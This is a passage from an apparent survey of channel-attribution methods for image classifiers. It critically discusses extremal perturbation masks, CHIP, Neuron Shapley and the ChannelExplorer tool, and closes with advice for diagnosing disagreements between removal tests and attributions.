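Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, search for the smallest set of channels that is enough to keep a class's score. They multiply each of the 528 channels in a middle layer of GoogLeNet by a number between 0 and 1, and adjust these numbers by gradient descent. If *A* is the layer's activations, Φ the class logit computed from them and **m** the list of multipliers, the best mask with *a* channels is

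$$\mathbf m_a=\arg\max_{\mathbf m}\;\Phi(\mathbf m\odot A)-\lambda\,\lVert\mathrm{sort}(\mathbf m)-\mathbf r_a\rVert^2$$

The list $\mathbf r_a$ contains 528 − *a* zeros followed by *a* ones. Comparing it with the sorted multipliers forces about *a* of them to be 1 and the rest to be 0, without specifying which. Fong and colleagues optimise the mask for 21 values of *a* between 1 and 528 and choose the smallest mask that keeps the logit at least as high as the original. In one example, 25 channels were enough.

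To go from single images to a whole class, the paper averages the masks over all of the class's ImageNet validation images and takes the channel with the highest average. It shows two such channels, and both look highly specific to their class. It gives no measurements for the rest, so these examples illustrate the method more than they test it.

A mask of this kind finds channels that are *sufficient*. In the redundant example, either channel alone keeps the output at 1, so the smallest mask keeps an arbitrary one and drops the other. Fong and colleagues also describe a version that searches for what to delete to suppress the score, which they apply to image regions. Applied to the channels in the redundant example, it would have to remove both.

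The mask also has the problems of a single logit. In the laptop example, the three contributions to the laptop logit are −1, 3 and 2, and the target is their total, 4. The smallest mask that reaches this target keeps the rectangular keys and the shared texture, and does so partly by discarding the round buttons, which lower the logit. So a channel outside the mask may be irrelevant, redundant or evidence against the class. If the target is instead the contrast with the remote control, which is 1.5, the rectangular keys alone are enough and the mask no longer includes the texture. The method works with any differentiable score, so an analyst could easily use the contrast as the target.

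### CHIP

Cui, Wang and Wang (2019), in *CHIP*, use random removals. They put a gate on every channel of a layer, close a random selection of gates and record how the network's class predictions change. They repeat this with about 100 sets of gates per training image, or around a hundred million altered networks for ImageNet. They then fit a linear model for each class:

$$\min_{\mathbf w_c}\;\frac12\sum_{n,s}h(\mathbf d_n)\,f^c(X_s)\,\big(\mathbf w_c\cdot\mathbf z_{s,n}-g^c(X_s,\mathbf d_n)\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf w_c\rVert_1$$

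For image $X_s$ and gate setting $\mathbf d_n$, **z** is the list of pooled activations after gating and $g^c$ is the altered network's prediction for class *c*. The weights $\mathbf w_c$ measure each channel's importance to the class. The factor *h* gives more influence to networks with few closed gates, and the intact network's prediction $f^c$ gives more influence to images that score higher for the class. The last term pushes most weights to zero.

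This can detect redundant channels because some of the random settings close both channels' gates. For $\min(1,a_1+a_2)$, if the number of open gates is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and we leave out *h* and the sparsity term, the best fit gives each channel a weight of 0.6. That is close to the Shapley value of 0.5, whereas removing one channel at a time gives each a score of zero.

However, the weights can reflect correlation as well as cause and effect. The pooled activations vary both because gates close and because the images differ, so a channel that happens to be more active on easily recognised zebras could gain weight even if the network didn't depend on it.

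Cui and colleagues compared the weights for "bullfrog", "tree frog" and "zebra" in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. Only a small share of the channels mattered to each class. The two frogs shared some important channels, while the tree frog and the zebra shared hardly any. This is what one would expect, though three classes are too few to establish a general rule. The most important channels for "tree frog" probably include general frog detectors, which can't explain why the network classified an image as a tree frog rather than a bullfrog. Ranking channels by their tree frog weight minus their bullfrog weight would better identify the ones that separate the two classes. An analyst could then remove the top-ranked channels and check whether the difference between the two frogs' scores changes as expected.

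### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou compute approximate Shapley values for all the filters of a network, across layers. Let *N* be the set of all *n* filters, and let *V*(*S*) be the network's performance when only the filters in *S* are intact. The value of filter *i* is

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

With two filters, this is the average over the two orders in the redundant example. It is the only formula that divides the total performance among the filters while meeting three conditions. A filter that never changes the performance gets zero. Two interchangeable filters get equal values. If the performance measure is the sum of two measures, each filter's value is the sum of its values under those two measures. The last condition makes the method easy to apply to a contrast between two logits, because a filter's value for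 their difference equals the difference between its values for each.

The sum has a term for every subset of filters, which is far too many to compute for Inception-v3, a convolutional network with 17,216 filters. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders, remove filters in each order and average the change in performance that each removal causes. They stop going through an order once the network has almost stopped working, and count the remaining filters as contributing nothing. They also stop sampling a filter once it is clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a smaller network, each of these shortcuts cut the computation roughly tenfold.

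Removing the 10 most critical filters lowered accuracy over all ImageNet classes from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change it. The random filters are a weak control because the critical filters tend to be in the early layers, where a disturbance passes through every later layer. Random filters from the same layers and with similar activation would be a fairer comparison.

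For single classes, Ghorbani and Zou measured performance by the share of the class's images that the network recognises. The critical filters were now more common in deeper layers. For "zebra" they included a detector of diagonal stripes, and for "dumbbell" a detector of dumbbell shapes and another of people with bare arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells. Removing the top 40 filters greatly reduced recognition of each of the four classes they show and left overall accuracy intact. Overall accuracy held up partly because they had first excluded the 20% of filters that contribute most to it. That exclusion also meant that a filter important for recognising both zebras and many other animals could not appear on the zebra list.

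Ghorbani and Zou compared Shapley values with conductance, the path-based measure described earlier. For "carousel", removing ten filters chosen by Shapley value lowered recognition to 20%, against 64% for ten chosen by conductance. With twenty filters, the figures were 8% and 40%. This is expected, since Shapley values are computed from the same kind of removal that the test uses. The comparison shows which method is better at finding filters whose removal does damage, but not necessarily which better describes the intact network. Most of the subsets used to compute a Shapley value are heavily damaged networks, so the problem of abnormal inputs is worse than with single removals.

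Ranking channels by Shapley value can also hide widespread redundancy. If any one of ten channels can bring the output $\min(1,\sum_i a_i)$ to 1 alone, each has a Shapley value of 0.1. A channel that adds 0.2 that no other channel can supply would rank above all ten, even though the ten together contribute five times as much.

Some filters have negative values, which means that performance tends to improve without them. It is therefore useful to look for removals that help. Ghorbani and Zou took a network that classifies faces by gender and removed the filters with the most negative values, measured on a set of faces balanced by sex and skin colour. Accuracy on black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. They seem to have chosen the filters and measured the gain on the same faces, so the gain could be smaller on new faces.

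### Tracing poor separation to a layer

*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2026) describes an interactive tool that helps with deciding where to test by showing which layers of a network respond similarly to two classes. For each image, the tool lists the most active channels in a layer. For each pair of images, it then divides the number of channels on both lists by the number on either list. If this ratio is high for images of different classes, the layer separates the classes poorly by activation. The tool also ranks individual channels by how differently they respond to the chosen classes.

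Nine graduate students used the tool by Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues on InceptionV3 with five animal classes. All nine found that white sharks and tiger sharks overlapped most, and traced confusing images back to a similar range of late layers. Their agreement shows that people can read the display consistently, but not that those layers cause the network's mistakes. The tool uses the absolute size of activations, and its developers state that this measures responsiveness, not causal effects. The two shark classes could share nearly all their active channels and still be easy to tell apart if their output weights differ enough.

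The paper tests the channel ranking by removing channels. In the last convolutional stage of InceptionV3, the lowest-ranked channels often responded to the borders or corners of images. Removing up to 74% of the stage's channels left mean average precision at 0.498, compared with 0.500 before. The paper gives the order of removal as descending importance, but the rest of the passage only makes sense if the least important channels went first. It also compares this method with two standard pruning methods on VGG16. Removing a random 74% of the same stage's channels would be a more informative comparison, because the stage may be so redundant that the ranking hardly matters.

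An average over 1,000 classes can also hide serious damage to a few of them. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that channels contributing little to the selected classes may still be useful for others. For the two sharks, the next step would be to remove the channels they share and measure the contrasts between classes again. If those channels detect sharks in general, the contrast between the two species should barely change, and the contrast between either shark and another class such as hen should fall.

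### When removal contradicts the attribution

If removing a channel with a large contribution has no effect, the most likely cause is redundancy or a score that is too coarse. The analyst can first switch from accuracy to the contrast, which picks up changes smaller than the margin. If the contrast doesn't change either, the analyst can remove the channel together with those most similar to it. If only removing the group has an effect, the channels are redundant. If there is still no effect, the replacement may be close to the channel's actual value on these images, as when a channel that hardly varies is replaced by its average. It is reasonable to suspect the attribution itself only after ruling this out. Possible faults include a noisy gradient or an LRP rule that hides cancellation.

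*Equal damage to all classes* suggests that the channel encodes a general feature, such as an edge or colour, that most later channels depend on. This is common in early layers, and the critical filters of Inception-v3 are probably of this kind. Equal damage can also mean that the removal has pushed later layers into an abnormal state. To distinguish the two, the analyst can remove random channels of equal activation. If that does as much damage, the test is too disruptive to be informative about this channel, and the analyst should try a milder replacement or a smaller group. Damage here means lost accuracy or smaller contrasts, not an equal fall in every logit.

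A *change of sign when the baseline changes* is often harmless, for the same reason that a negative conductance can be. The channel supports the class but is less active on this photograph than at one of the baselines. For example, if a last-layer channel has a weight of +1 to "zebra", a pooled activation of 2 on this photograph and an average of 3 over all images, it contributes +2 measured from zero and −1 measured from the average.

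In earlier layers, the sign can also change because the channel's effect reverses as its activation increases. A moderate amount of stripes might favour "zebra" and a very large amount "tiger". To check for this, the analyst can set the channel to a series of values between zero and its usual maximum and plot the contrast. If the line always slopes the same way, the channel's effect has one direction, and the sign changed because the two baselines compare the channel's activation with different values. If the slope changes direction, the channel has no single sign for that pair of classes, and any statement about its effect has to give the range of activation in which it holds.
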